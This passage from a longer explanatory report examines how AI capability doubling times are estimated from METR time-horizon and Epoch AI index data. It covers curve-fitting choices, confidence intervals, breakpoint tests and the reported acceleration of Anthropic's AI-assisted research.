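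Adding a model that barely sets a record can shorten the estimated doubling time. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, compared with 3.5 minutes for the original. Adding it to the six models shortens the doubling time from 152 days to 138, because it lies well below the line early in the window, which pulls that end down and makes the line steeper.

The trend line also depends on which models METR chooses to test. METR gives priority to models whose evaluation helps to assess the risks of AI acting autonomously. The METR tracker carries a warning not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models, and it lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those without an estimate.

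On the horizontal axis, Kwa and colleagues plot the date a company first publicly announced each model. The end of training would be a better date for studying how quickly companies improve their models, but outsiders usually have to estimate it. If every company waited three months between training and release, the line would shift sideways by three months and keep its slope, but a delay that changed over time would change the slope. For example, if the delay for GPT-4 had been six months longer than for the five later models, the doubling time in the six-model fit would be 184 days when measured by training date, instead of 152. In one robustness check, Kwa and colleagues used estimated training dates and found their results largely unchanged.

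Ordinary least squares gives every point the same weight, however imprecise it is. Weighted least squares divides each squared distance from the line by the variance of that point's estimate. The weights hardly matter for the six models, because the intervals around their horizons are about equally wide, measured in doublings. Kwa and colleagues also found little difference between the two methods, but their data stopped in early 2025, before any model's horizon came close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

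Claude Opus 4.6 is a different case. Given its wide interval, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration at the start of 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. The last three rows of the table support him. Without GPT-4, moving this one model from the bottom of its interval to the top changes the doubling time from 146 days to 68. With GPT-4 in the fit, the same move changes it from 156 days to 125. (The 12-hour estimate includes METR's March correction and the January estimates don't, so the rows show sensitivity and shouldn't replace METR's figures.)

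### Errors that the models share

The doubling time is less uncertain than the wide intervals around individual horizons suggest. Every model attempts the same tasks, and models tend to succeed on the same ones. In the original paper, the correlation between pairs of models averaged about 0.73. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI, all the horizons will be too long. But multiplying every horizon by the same factor adds the same amount to every logarithm, which raises the line without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any model's horizon.

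The errors stop cancelling when they are larger for some task lengths than for others, because the horizons of weak and strong models depend on different parts of the suite. Kwa and colleagues met this problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source software projects. They found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. The human times in SWE-bench Verified are estimates by annotators, who appear to have badly underestimated the easiest problems. Kwa and colleagues assumed that fixes in the under-15-minute category took 3.9 minutes, but four of these problems took METR's engineers 33 minutes on average.

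This error shortened the horizons of weak models most. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.83 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks. OpenAI's o1, released nine months later, had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. Between the two models, the horizon rose about 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified and sixfold on METR's tasks.

METR's own suite is less reliable for long tasks. Only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, and only recent models can do many of those tasks. In its January note, METR credits its researcher Tom Cunningham with observing that a consistent error in the estimated times could make the trend's acceleration in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was. Such an error would affect the slope since 2019 less, because the tasks in the suite range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000.

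### What the confidence interval covers

METR computes its interval for the doubling time with the same hierarchical bootstrap it uses for single horizons, but also refits the trend line to each of 10,000 resamples. METR describes the interval as the range of doubling times to expect from an entirely new set of tasks. It is therefore too wide for judging whether two overlapping task suites, such as METR's old and new ones, disagree.

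Statistical software usually prints a different interval, which it calculates from the scatter of the points around the line. For the six models it runs from 129 to 187 days, and without GPT-4 it runs from 76 to 257 days. The second range contains all three of METR's doubling times, so nine months of data can't distinguish between them. Intervals of this kind allow for chance differences between models, which METR's bootstrap leaves out because it keeps the list of models fixed, but they wrongly assume that the models' errors are independent.

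Neither interval accounts for errors in the human times or in the assumed success curve. Correcting for noise in the human times would mainly lower the horizons of the strongest models, which METR (2026) roughly estimates would fall by about 30%. Lowering only Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by that much lengthens the doubling time by six days if the fit includes GPT-4 and by 31 days if it doesn't.

METR's two-stage method discards some information because it fits the trend line to the estimated horizons as if they were ordinary data points. An independent reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, instead estimated task difficulty, model ability and the trend together in a single Bayesian model. It found a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), or about 131 days (113 to 155). This is close to METR's figure, which suggests that fitting in two stages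 makes little difference. But the reanalysis uses the same runs and treats the same human times as exact, so its author considers the interval too narrow.

Both kinds of interval also assume a straight line, so checking whether the pace changed within the window needs a separate test. They describe uncertainty in the slope, so the next model can fall well off the line even if the intervals are correct. A prediction interval for that model would have to be wider.

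### Where the measure has its zero

A doubling time also depends on the point from which the quantity is counted. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses a measure called coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In August 2026 the group cited surveys of Anthropic employees in which uplift had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months.

Uplift rose from 1.25 to 4, a factor of 3.2 or 1.68 doublings, so it doubled every 4.2 months. But an uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so the added speed is uplift minus 1, which rose from 0.25 to 3. That is a factor of 12, or 3.58 doublings, so the added speed doubled about every two months. Both calculations are correct, and two data points can't show which quantity grows exponentially.

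The AI Futures Project uses uplift minus 1, and extrapolating backwards supports this choice. If uplift itself had doubled every 4.2 months, it would have been about 0.17x a year before the first survey, meaning AI had slowed engineers to a sixth of their normal speed. If uplift minus 1 is what doubles, it shrinks towards zero in earlier months, so uplift approaches 1x, which is normal speed. The group also lengthened its estimated doubling time from two months to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the second survey, was ahead of Anthropic's usual rate of progress. For the longer estimate, the group used the date at which a model that strong would have appeared on the long-term trend.

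The surveys are less reliable than the arithmetic. The first figure is a median from employees picked for their heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The AI Futures Project accepts that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this bias would have to grow over time to distort the trend much. That is true if employees exaggerate the added speed by a constant factor. But if they exaggerate their total speed by a constant 20%, the true values are 1.04x and 3.33x, and uplift minus 1 doubled every 1.2 months. When uplift is close to 1, even a modest error is large compared with uplift minus 1.

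Informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026 produced claims of speedups of up to 12x. Infobae reported that METR considered them very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

### What a reported doubling time must state

Readers need the following details to check a doubling time or compare it with another. The right-hand column gives them for METR's 131-day figure.

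| Detail | METR's figure since 2023 |
|---|---|
| The quantity, and what counts as zero | 50% time horizon in human time; zero means no task at all |
| Where the values come from | Scored runs on the 228-task suite of January 2026, before the March correction |
| First and last date in the fit | March 2023 to November 2025 |
| Models included, and the rule for choosing them | Drawn from 14 re-estimated models, 11 of which METR counts as state of the art |
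| Date given to each model | Public release |
| Fitting method and weights | Ordinary least squares on the logarithm of the horizon, with equal weights |
| Interval, and the errors it covers | 107 to 161 days; covers the sampling of task families, tasks and runs |
| Result for other reasonable windows | 196 days since 2019, 89 days since 2024 |

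## Choosing between exponential, accelerating and levelling-off curves

A single doubling time describes a whole trend only if growth is exponential. But over a few years of noisy data, an exponential curve can fit about as well as one that levels off or one that reaches infinity on a particular date.

### The curves and their growth rates

In this table, y₀ is the starting value and r is a growth rate, as before. K is a ceiling, and T is the time when a curve becomes infinite.

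| Shape | Equation | Growth rate | Successive doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | y = y₀ · e^(rt) | r | take equally long |
| Logistic | y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) | r(1 − y/K) | take longer and longer, and stop once y passes K/2 |
| Quadratic on a log scale | ln y = ln y₀ + rt + ct² | r + 2ct | take less and less time (if c is positive) |
| Hyperbolic | y = y₀ / (1 − t/T) | 1/(T − t) | each take half as long as the one before |
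| Shrinking doubling time | y = y₀ / (1 − t/T)^a | a/(T − t) | each take a fixed percentage less time than the one before |

On an ordinary axis, a logistic curve gets steeper until its inflection point, t₀, where it reaches half its ceiling. On a logarithmic axis it has no inflection point. It bends downward from the start, and by t₀ its proportional growth rate has already halved. METR's success curve has the same S shape, but it runs over task length instead of calendar time.

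A hyperbola's growth rate is proportional to its current value, so each doubling takes half the time left before T. The exponent a is 1 for the hyperbola, and a larger a makes the acceleration milder. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a is about 6.6. The quadratic curve also accelerates but stays finite at every date.

### Why early data don't reveal a ceiling

A logistic's growth rate is r(1 − y/K), where K is the ceiling, so it has fallen by only 1% when y is 1% of K, and by 10% when y is 10% of K. The curve's height gives no clearer sign of levelling off, since a logistic at 10% of its ceiling is exactly 10% below the exponential it initially followed.

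If the time horizon had a ceiling of 120 hours, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, would be a tenth of the way to it, and its horizon without the ceiling would have been 13.3 hours. The interval around METR's estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the difference would be undetectable. Even at half the ceiling, a model would be only a factor of two below the original exponential, about the usual error in a single horizon estimate.

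The slowdown then arrives quickly. Going from 10% of the ceiling to 50% takes 3.2 of the original doubling times, or just over a year if each was four months. A ceiling that no statistical test can detect now could therefore halve the growth rate in about a year.

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) examines how much of an S-curve an analyst must see to estimate its ceiling. Debecker and Modis fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data with known ceilings, varying the noise and the portion of the curve that the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that the error in the ceiling stays below 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%. Estimates of AI time horizons have errors much larger than 10%, and nobody knows whether they cover half of the curve's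 range.

S-curve fits also tend to underestimate the ceiling. Modis (2007) warns in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as possible, and that noisier data make this worse. He compensates by fitting several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent data more weight. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

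Before fitting a logistic, Modis looks for a reason to expect one, which is that something multiplies while competing for a limited resource. An epidemic qualifies because infections cause more infections and the population is finite. Without such a reason, he accepts a good fit over a large section of the curve as evidence. For the time horizon, nobody has identified a resource whose size would set the ceiling in hours, and early data cover only a small section of the curve.

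### Why early data don't reveal acceleration

The opposite risk is easy to show with a sum. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time for all the doublings is

4 + 4 · 0.9 + 4 · 0.9² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. An exponential with a constant 4-month doubling time achieves ten in the same period.

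| Months since start | Growth, constant doubling time | Growth, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8-fold | 10-fold |
| 24 | 64-fold | 415-fold |
| 36 | 512-fold | 3.8 million-fold |
| 40 | 1,024-fold | infinite |

After a year, the two curves differ by less than the usual error in one horizon estimate. An analyst who didn't know the true doubling time would see an even smaller difference, because they could fit an exponential that doubles every 3.5 months, which stays within about 11% of the accelerating curve for the whole year.

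A time horizon, unlike revenue, could become infinite. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do everything human experts can do, with at least a 50% success rate, would have an infinite 50% horizon by definition, because no task would be too long for it. If anyone builds such a system, the trend must at some point have grown faster than any exponential. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show when that would happen. Horizons could grow exponentially for many more years and then jump suddenly, so the argument doesn't show that doublings are getting shorter now.

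Forecasts that include acceleration depend heavily on how strong it is. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how much the difficulty changes from one doubling to the next. According to METR's January 2026 note, changing that parameter alone can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to estimate it from.

### Ways of comparing shapes

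The simplest comparison is in-sample fit, or how closely each curve matches the data used to fit it. The usual measure is R², the share of the variance in the data that the curve accounts for. On a logarithmic scale, a high R² is weak evidence of a curve's shape, because a quantity that has grown a thousandfold varies so much that any steadily rising line accounts for most of the variance.

A straight line can fit the logarithms of the data closely even when growth isn't exponential. For noise-free points on a logistic curve that starts at about a thousandth of its ceiling and ends at half of it, the line has an R² of 0.997. For noise-free points from the first 24 months of the accelerating curve in the table, the R² is 0.986, but twelve months later the line is too low by a factor of about 800.

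Curves with more parameters always fit at least as well as simpler versions of themselves, so in-sample fit favours complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by charging for each parameter. For a least-squares fit with k parameters to n points it is

BIC = n · ln(SSE/n) + k · ln n

where SSE is the sum of squared errors, and the lowest value wins. With 12 models, a third parameter has to reduce the squared errors by at least 19% to earn its place. A difference D in BIC corresponds to odds of roughly e^(D/2) to 1, so a difference of 2 means less than 3 to 1.

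Held-out prediction, in which the analyst fits each curve to part of the data and scores it on the rest, is closer to what forecasters need. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used this method to compare candidate curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, on four measures of capability, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. The choice of held-out data matters, though. Nguyen and Fithian used cross-validated scores to choose between success curves, but those scores don't involve release dates, so they have no bearing on the shape of the trend over time.

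In 2025, Kwa and colleagues compared curve shapes by in-sample fit. For the 12 frontier models released since 2019, the exponential had an R² of at least 0.96, while a linear trend and a hyperbola fitted poorly. They also considered a logistic and a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself changes exponentially, but chose neither because with so few models the extra parameters would probably have fitted noise. With no sign of levelling off in the data, they considered it "essentially impossible" to predict when a plateau would come.

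The hyperbola's poor fit doesn't rule out other curves that become infinite at a finite date. GPT-2 and o3 are 11.7 doublings and 74 months apart. A plain hyperbola through both would take 37 months for the first doubling and about two days for the tenth, which is far from what the data show. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, a curve through the same two models has a first doubling of 10.4 months and a recent one of about 3.4 months. Those values are plausible, since METR's doubling time is 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. This curve becomes infinite in late 2027. It isn't a forecast, because a curve can be drawn through any two points, and a trend with a single change of slope could explain the same numbers.

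### The same data on two scales

The choice of curve can depend on the scale on which the analyst measures errors. For the six models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 whose doubling time came to 152 days above, the squared errors around the exponential, measured in logarithms, add up to 0.466. Adding a t² term lowers the sum to 0.306. This reduces the first part of the BIC by 2.5, while the penalty for the extra parameter adds 1.8, so the accelerating curve has the lower BIC by 0.7. A logistic fits no better than the exponential on this scale, because the points bend slightly upward and a logistic can only bend downward, so its best-fitting ceiling is infinite.

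When errors are measured in minutes, the squared errors around the best exponential add up to about 2,090, and a logistic with a ceiling of 7.4 hours lowers the sum to about 1,340. The logistic comes out ahead by 0.9, with its inflection point in August 2025. An error of 30% in the horizon of Opus 4.5 is 96 minutes, or 27 times GPT-4's entire horizon, so GPT-4 has almost no effect on a fit in minutes. The few strongest models largely determine the curve, and growth between the last two of them happened to be slower than average.

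| Curve | Errors measured in | Prediction for Claude Opus 4.6 | One-month horizon (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | logarithms | 6.7 hours | January 2028 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | logarithms | 9.2 hours | March 2027 |
| Logistic | minutes | 6.3 hours | never |

Both BIC differences amount to odds of about 1.5 to 1, which is almost no evidence. All three predictions for the next model, Opus 4.6, fall within its interval, so its result doesn't distinguish between the curves either. BIC values are comparable only between curves fitted on the same scale, so the quadratic's 0.7 can't be compared directly with the logistic's 0.9.

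It is better to fit the time horizon on a logarithmic scale. Least squares assumes errors of equal size at every point, but METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, a factor of two whether it is four minutes or four hours. Taking logarithms makes them roughly equal in size. However, it also turns an exponential into a straight line, which makes the exponential the simplest candidate. Lewis regards the ECI's nearly straight line and the time horizon's steep curve as essentially the same picture. On that view, "exponential" describes the measure and not AI capability itself.

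### The claim that the horizon has passed its inflection point

The best-known case for levelling off is a February 2026 paper from the Wharton business school, later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. It fits a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to METR's data and finds that the inflection point has already passed. It also attributes to METR the claim that such curves put the inflection point far in the future. Kwa and colleagues give no such date in their discussion of curve shapes, and warn only that a plateau can't be predicted.

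The team minimised squared errors in the horizon itself rather than its logarithm. On the six models above, that method alone produces an inflection point in the past. The team acknowledged that comparing their fit with METR's was unfair because the two fits minimise different errors, and that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

Later models provide a test. A logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, so if the curve had passed that point and was near 4 hours 49 minutes, METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, its ceiling was below about 9 hours 40 minutes. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released that same February, but this alone is weak evidence because the interval starts at 5.3 hours. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in the spring, was at least 16 hours, well above any such ceiling. Some of the corrections discussed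 earlier would lower that figure, but most of them would also lower the ceiling, because they would lower the horizons used to calculate it.

The paper's second model is harder to test. It treats capability as the product of base capability and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. Reasoning starts with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, and on an S-curve the growth rate eventually falls to zero. The model must therefore level off, whatever the data, unless a third part is added. The paper acknowledges this assumption: "unless significant breakthroughs happen, progress will plateau."

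The team presented this model as a plausible alternative to METR's exponential and did not claim to have proved that progress was ending. The two curves give similar projections until about July 2026, so results from AI models released that spring can't show which fits better. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues still found exponential growth in some capabilities. That counts against a general plateau starting in July, but a later one is still possible.

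Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the episode to argue that people tend to call plateaus too early. It notes that the next model released after the analysis did not fit the predicted curve, and it compares the paper with official forecasts that wrongly predicted, year after year, that the growth of solar power would soon level off. These examples were chosen because the forecasts failed. The post also gives an example where growth did stop, the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 km/h since engineers reached the limits of the last engine type and nobody paid for another.

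For people who have no model of what drives a process, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule that the process will last about as long again as it has so far. If AI's rapid progress began in 2019 and has lasted seven years, the chance that it ends within the next two is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. But the answer depends on the starting date. If we count instead from 2024, when a faster trend began, the chance of a change within two years is 1 − 2/4, or 50%.

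### One model, four trajectories

Jonas Moss's Bayesian reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, is the most careful comparison of curve shapes on METR's data. Moss fitted versions of his joint model, described earlier, to the passes and failures on the enlarged suite, changing only the assumed path of ability over time.

Moss tried four paths for ability, which is measured on a logarithmic scale of task length. A linear path means exponential growth of the horizon, a quadratic path accelerates, a saturating path levels off, and a power law can bend either way. The fitted power law accelerated. The four paths differed by at most about 6 points on a leave-one-out score of predictive accuracy, and their predicted probabilities of success were almost equally accurate. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The data hardly changed the range of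 dates he had assumed before fitting, so they contain almost no information about such a date.

The forecasts differ far more than the fits. The table gives average dates for two horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets for the 50% success rate. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project's forecast of automated programming.

| Path of ability | One month, 50% success | 125 years, 50% success | One month, 80% success on a random task |
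|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) | Oct 2030 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) | Jan 2029 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) | June 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | almost never |

Leave-one-out scores measure how well a curve fills small gaps in the data, which is easier than predicting how next year's models will perform. Four curves that nearly match over the past data will nearly always score alike. With the scores this close, the forecast depends mostly on which path the analyst thought likely beforehand, as Moss himself says.

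In a reply to the post, a METR researcher objected that the analysis left out the models before GPT-4. They expected the full record since 2019 to favour exponential growth or a power law slightly faster than exponential. Moss refitted all four curves with those models included, and the scores moved even closer together, to within about 3 points. But the early models introduced a visible kink in the data that no single smooth curve fitted well.

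### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also found that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in how hard they are for AI. In his model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. An 80% horizon can therefore mean either the "typical" horizon, the length at which an AI has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, or the "marginal" horizon, the length at which it completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks. The two are equal at 50%, but at 80% the marginal horizon is much shorter, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones can raise it.

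METR had published an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss got 21 minutes for the typical horizon and 0.8 minutes for the marginal one. He thinks the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, because users can't choose to have only tasks of average difficulty.

The METR researcher agreed with Moss about which version of the horizon matters, but said METR's method already comes close to measuring it. METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks of a given length, and their varying difficulty makes the curve flatter and the 80% horizon shorter. For the latest model in the comparison, METR's figure was 42 minutes, between Moss's estimates of about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 minutes for the marginal one. Moss withdrew his statement that METR measures the typical horizon, but doubted that it measures the marginal one.

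A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and also calculated marginal horizons. For recent leading models, his 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were about a tenth as long. He suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times are estimates. If someone guesses one hour for a task that really takes five, Moss's model treats the task as unusually hard for AI, although only the time estimate is wrong. The statistician handled those tasks separately and calculated horizons only from tasks that people had completed. Moss accepted that this could explain part of the gap. Because the two marginal calculations fall on opposite sides of METR's figures, the tenfold correction isn't established.

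The correction also matters less for forecasts than its size suggests, because it shifts all the horizons without changing their growth rate. On the linear path, switching from typical to marginal delays the one-month, 80% date by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030. Switching to the quadratic path brings the later date forward by 21 months. So the shape of the curve matters about as much as the disputed factor of ten, even for a threshold only a few years away.

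## Testing whether the pace has changed

The accelerating curves in the previous section speed up continuously. A simpler possibility is that growth ran at one steady rate until some date and at a different steady rate afterwards. Analysts test for this with a piecewise fit, which joins two straight lines at a breakpoint. Epoch AI claims that frontier AI progress nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, and METR claims that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025.

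### Fitting two slopes

Let y be the measure on the scale where steady growth makes a straight line. For the ECI that is the score itself, and for a time horizon it is the logarithm. With a breakpoint at time τ, the fit is

y = a + b·t before τ

y = a + b·t + c·(t − τ) after τ

The slope is b before the breakpoint τ and b + c after it, so growth speeds up by a factor of (b + c)/b. Ordinary least squares finds a, b and c for any given τ. An analyst who doesn't know τ tries every plausible date and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

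Testing many dates makes the result look stronger than it is, because random scatter will make some date resemble a turning point. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would have a 40% risk of producing at least one. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true risk is lower, but still above 5%.

One remedy is to count the breakpoint's date as a parameter in the BIC. A change of slope at a searched date then adds two parameters, and with 12 models it has to reduce the squared errors by 34%, compared with 19% for a single parameter. A better remedy is to generate a thousand artificial series from a single straight line, with the same dates and scatter as the real data, and run the same search on each. If 200 of them show an improvement as large as the real one, the evidence for a breakpoint is weak.

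No penalty for searching over dates is needed if the analyst chooses the date before looking at the chart and for a reason unrelated to the scores. That reason could be the release of a new type of model. It also helps to exclude dates near either end of the data, where one or two models would determine the slope on that side.

### How a jump can pass for a faster trend

This piecewise fit assumes that the two lines meet. But progress can also jump to a higher level and then continue at the old pace, for example when a new training method brings a one-time gain. To allow for such a jump, the analyst adds a constant J to the fitted line after τ. J is the change in level, and c is the change in slope. For a time horizon measured in base-2 logarithms, a J of 1 doubles the horizon once but leaves the doubling time unchanged.

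In the invented series below, an index grows by 8 points a year, apart from a single jump of 6 points between months 18 and 24. The last column shows the best two-slope fit to the first 36 months, with the breakpoint chosen by search.

| Month | Index with one jump | Two-slope fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 104 | 104 |
| 12 | 108 | 108 |
| 18 | 112 | 113.8 |
| 24 | 122 | 119.6 |
| 30 | 126 | 125.4 |
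| 36 | 130 | 131.2 |
| 48 (forecast) | 138 | 142.8 |
| 60 (forecast) | 146 | 154.4 |

The fit places the breakpoint at month 12, before anything happened, and puts growth after it at 11.6 points a year, 45% faster than the earlier rate. Its largest error in the first three years is 2.4 points. Epoch AI's interval for o3 extends 2 to 3 points either side of the estimate, so an error of that size could easily go unnoticed in real data. The mistake becomes obvious only later, as the forecast drifts further above the index.

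In the same series, the search penalty changes which model the BIC favors. The two-slope model improves the BIC's fit term by 2.5 compared with a single straight line. An analyst who treated month 12 as known in advance would add a penalty of 1.9 for the extra slope and conclude that growth had accelerated. Counting the searched date as well raises the penalty to 3.9, so the BIC favors the single line. The single line is also wrong here, but it doesn't lead anyone to expect lasting faster growth.

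It is also easy to mistake a change in slope for a one-time jump. If growth doubles from 8 to 16 points a year, the index is 8 points above its old trend after one year, just as it would be after a jump of 8 points. After two years, the gap is still 8 points if there was a jump, but 16 if the slope changed. Distinguishing the two therefore takes several models released well after the break.

### Epoch AI's April 2024 breakpoint

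The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, an acceleration that Epoch AI rounds to 90%. Epoch AI looks for a single breakpoint in the index but cautions that real accelerations may be more gradual. If so, a piecewise fit would still return a date, but that date would mark only the rough middle of the change.

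The slower period was harder to measure than the faster one. Epoch extended its scores back to December 2021 to cover it, but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Even the score for GPT-4, from March 2023, has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, a width equal to more than two years of progress at the earlier rate.

Progress before the breakpoint was also uneven. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose by 7.2 points in the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by only 1.5 in the 13 months to April 2024. The breakpoint falls at the end of this slow stretch, which is where a search for a breakpoint would tend to put it. Some of the 90% may reflect an unusually slow year beforehand.

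Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to the growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. A new type of model could bring a one-time gain without making later progress faster. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best fit. This suggests that reasoning models started from a higher level and have since improved two to three times as fast as the others.

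A rough calculation from the published scores also suggests a mixture. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 and o1 in December, the record rose by 10 points. At the old rate of 8 points a year, it would have risen by 4.5. Over the next 11 months, up to Gemini 3 Pro, it rose by another 11.7 points, compared with 7.4 at the old rate. If reasoning models had brought only a jump, the record should have returned to its pre-2024 pace in this second period. Instead it rose at 12.7 points a year, which is faster than the old rate but slower than Epoch's 15. The calculation rests on only three models, and each score has an interval several points wide.

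The time horizon offers some support. Epoch found a 40% acceleration in METR's data, but dated it to October 2024, half a year later than the break in the ECI. A 40% steeper slope shortens a seven-month doubling time to five months. (METR's shorter doubling times for later windows aren't a breakpoint test, because the longer windows include the recent models too.)

Two measures that agree are less convincing if they share a flaw. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis suggests that the acceleration in both could be a measurement artefact, because people choose and build benchmarks with current models in mind. Reasoning models do best on problems with checkable answers, and both measures consist largely of such problems. This objection limits the claim of acceleration to problems of that kind, but doesn't refute it.

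A faster slope may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, and described a scenario in which the boost from reinforcement learning runs out and the seven-month doubling time returns by the end of 2026. On the public ECI, the faster pace has held. A later Epoch estimate, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024, which is too close to 15 to show either a return to the old rate or a second acceleration.

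### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, did find a second acceleration, at that one company. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 key employees. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main findings at length. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems that improve their successors.)

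METR gives two estimates, which press reports often merge. The first is a measurement. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The second is a judgement that also draws on interviews and internal records. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The range from 1.3 to 3 is the better guide, because a confidence interval covers only some of the possible errors. Thomas points out in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the 1.9x estimate varies by more than its interval when METR changes the method.

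Estimates of the acceleration depend heavily on models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the safety document that accompanied its release, had put the acceleration at 1.7x. Globaia notes that METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer unreleased models.

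These models also help distinguish a one-time jump from a change in slope. Claude Mythos Preview, from the spring of 2026, scored far above its predecessors on Anthropic's index. *Over eight months of progress in two* asked at the time whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend, but one model was not enough to tell. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump with no change in pace before or after it, but the internal models rule that out.

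The internal evidence against a single step is limited. In Anthropic's August risk report, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on the company's index. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi equates this lead to about a month of progress, though he suspects that the index understates the capability of a model built for internal research. If Model 2 was close to the old trend, most of the case against a single step comes from Models 3 and 4. Two models are little evidence about the pace after a jump, as the invented series shows, and outsiders can't examine how far above the old trend these two lie.

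Mixing released and unreleased models can also distort the slope if an analyst dates older models by their release and the newest by the end of training. If training ends two months before release, a year's worth of progress would appear to take ten months, and a constant pace would seem to have risen by a factor of 1.2.

The 1.9x acceleration is a ratio, so it depends as much on the baseline as on the recent models. METR lists several reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, including the possibility that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If a more typical baseline were 25% higher, the same recent progress would be an acceleration of about 1.5x. Epoch's public scores provide some evidence of a slow start, since Anthropic gained about 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, somewhat less than the 15 of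 the frontier as a whole. That gap alone could explain an acceleration of 1.2x, but not 1.9x.

### How much of the acceleration AI explains

A breakpoint shows when the pace changed, but not why. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, did not cause this change. According to Infobae, METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and the contributions are additive, AI use alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, and everything else alone would have raised it to 1.2 times.

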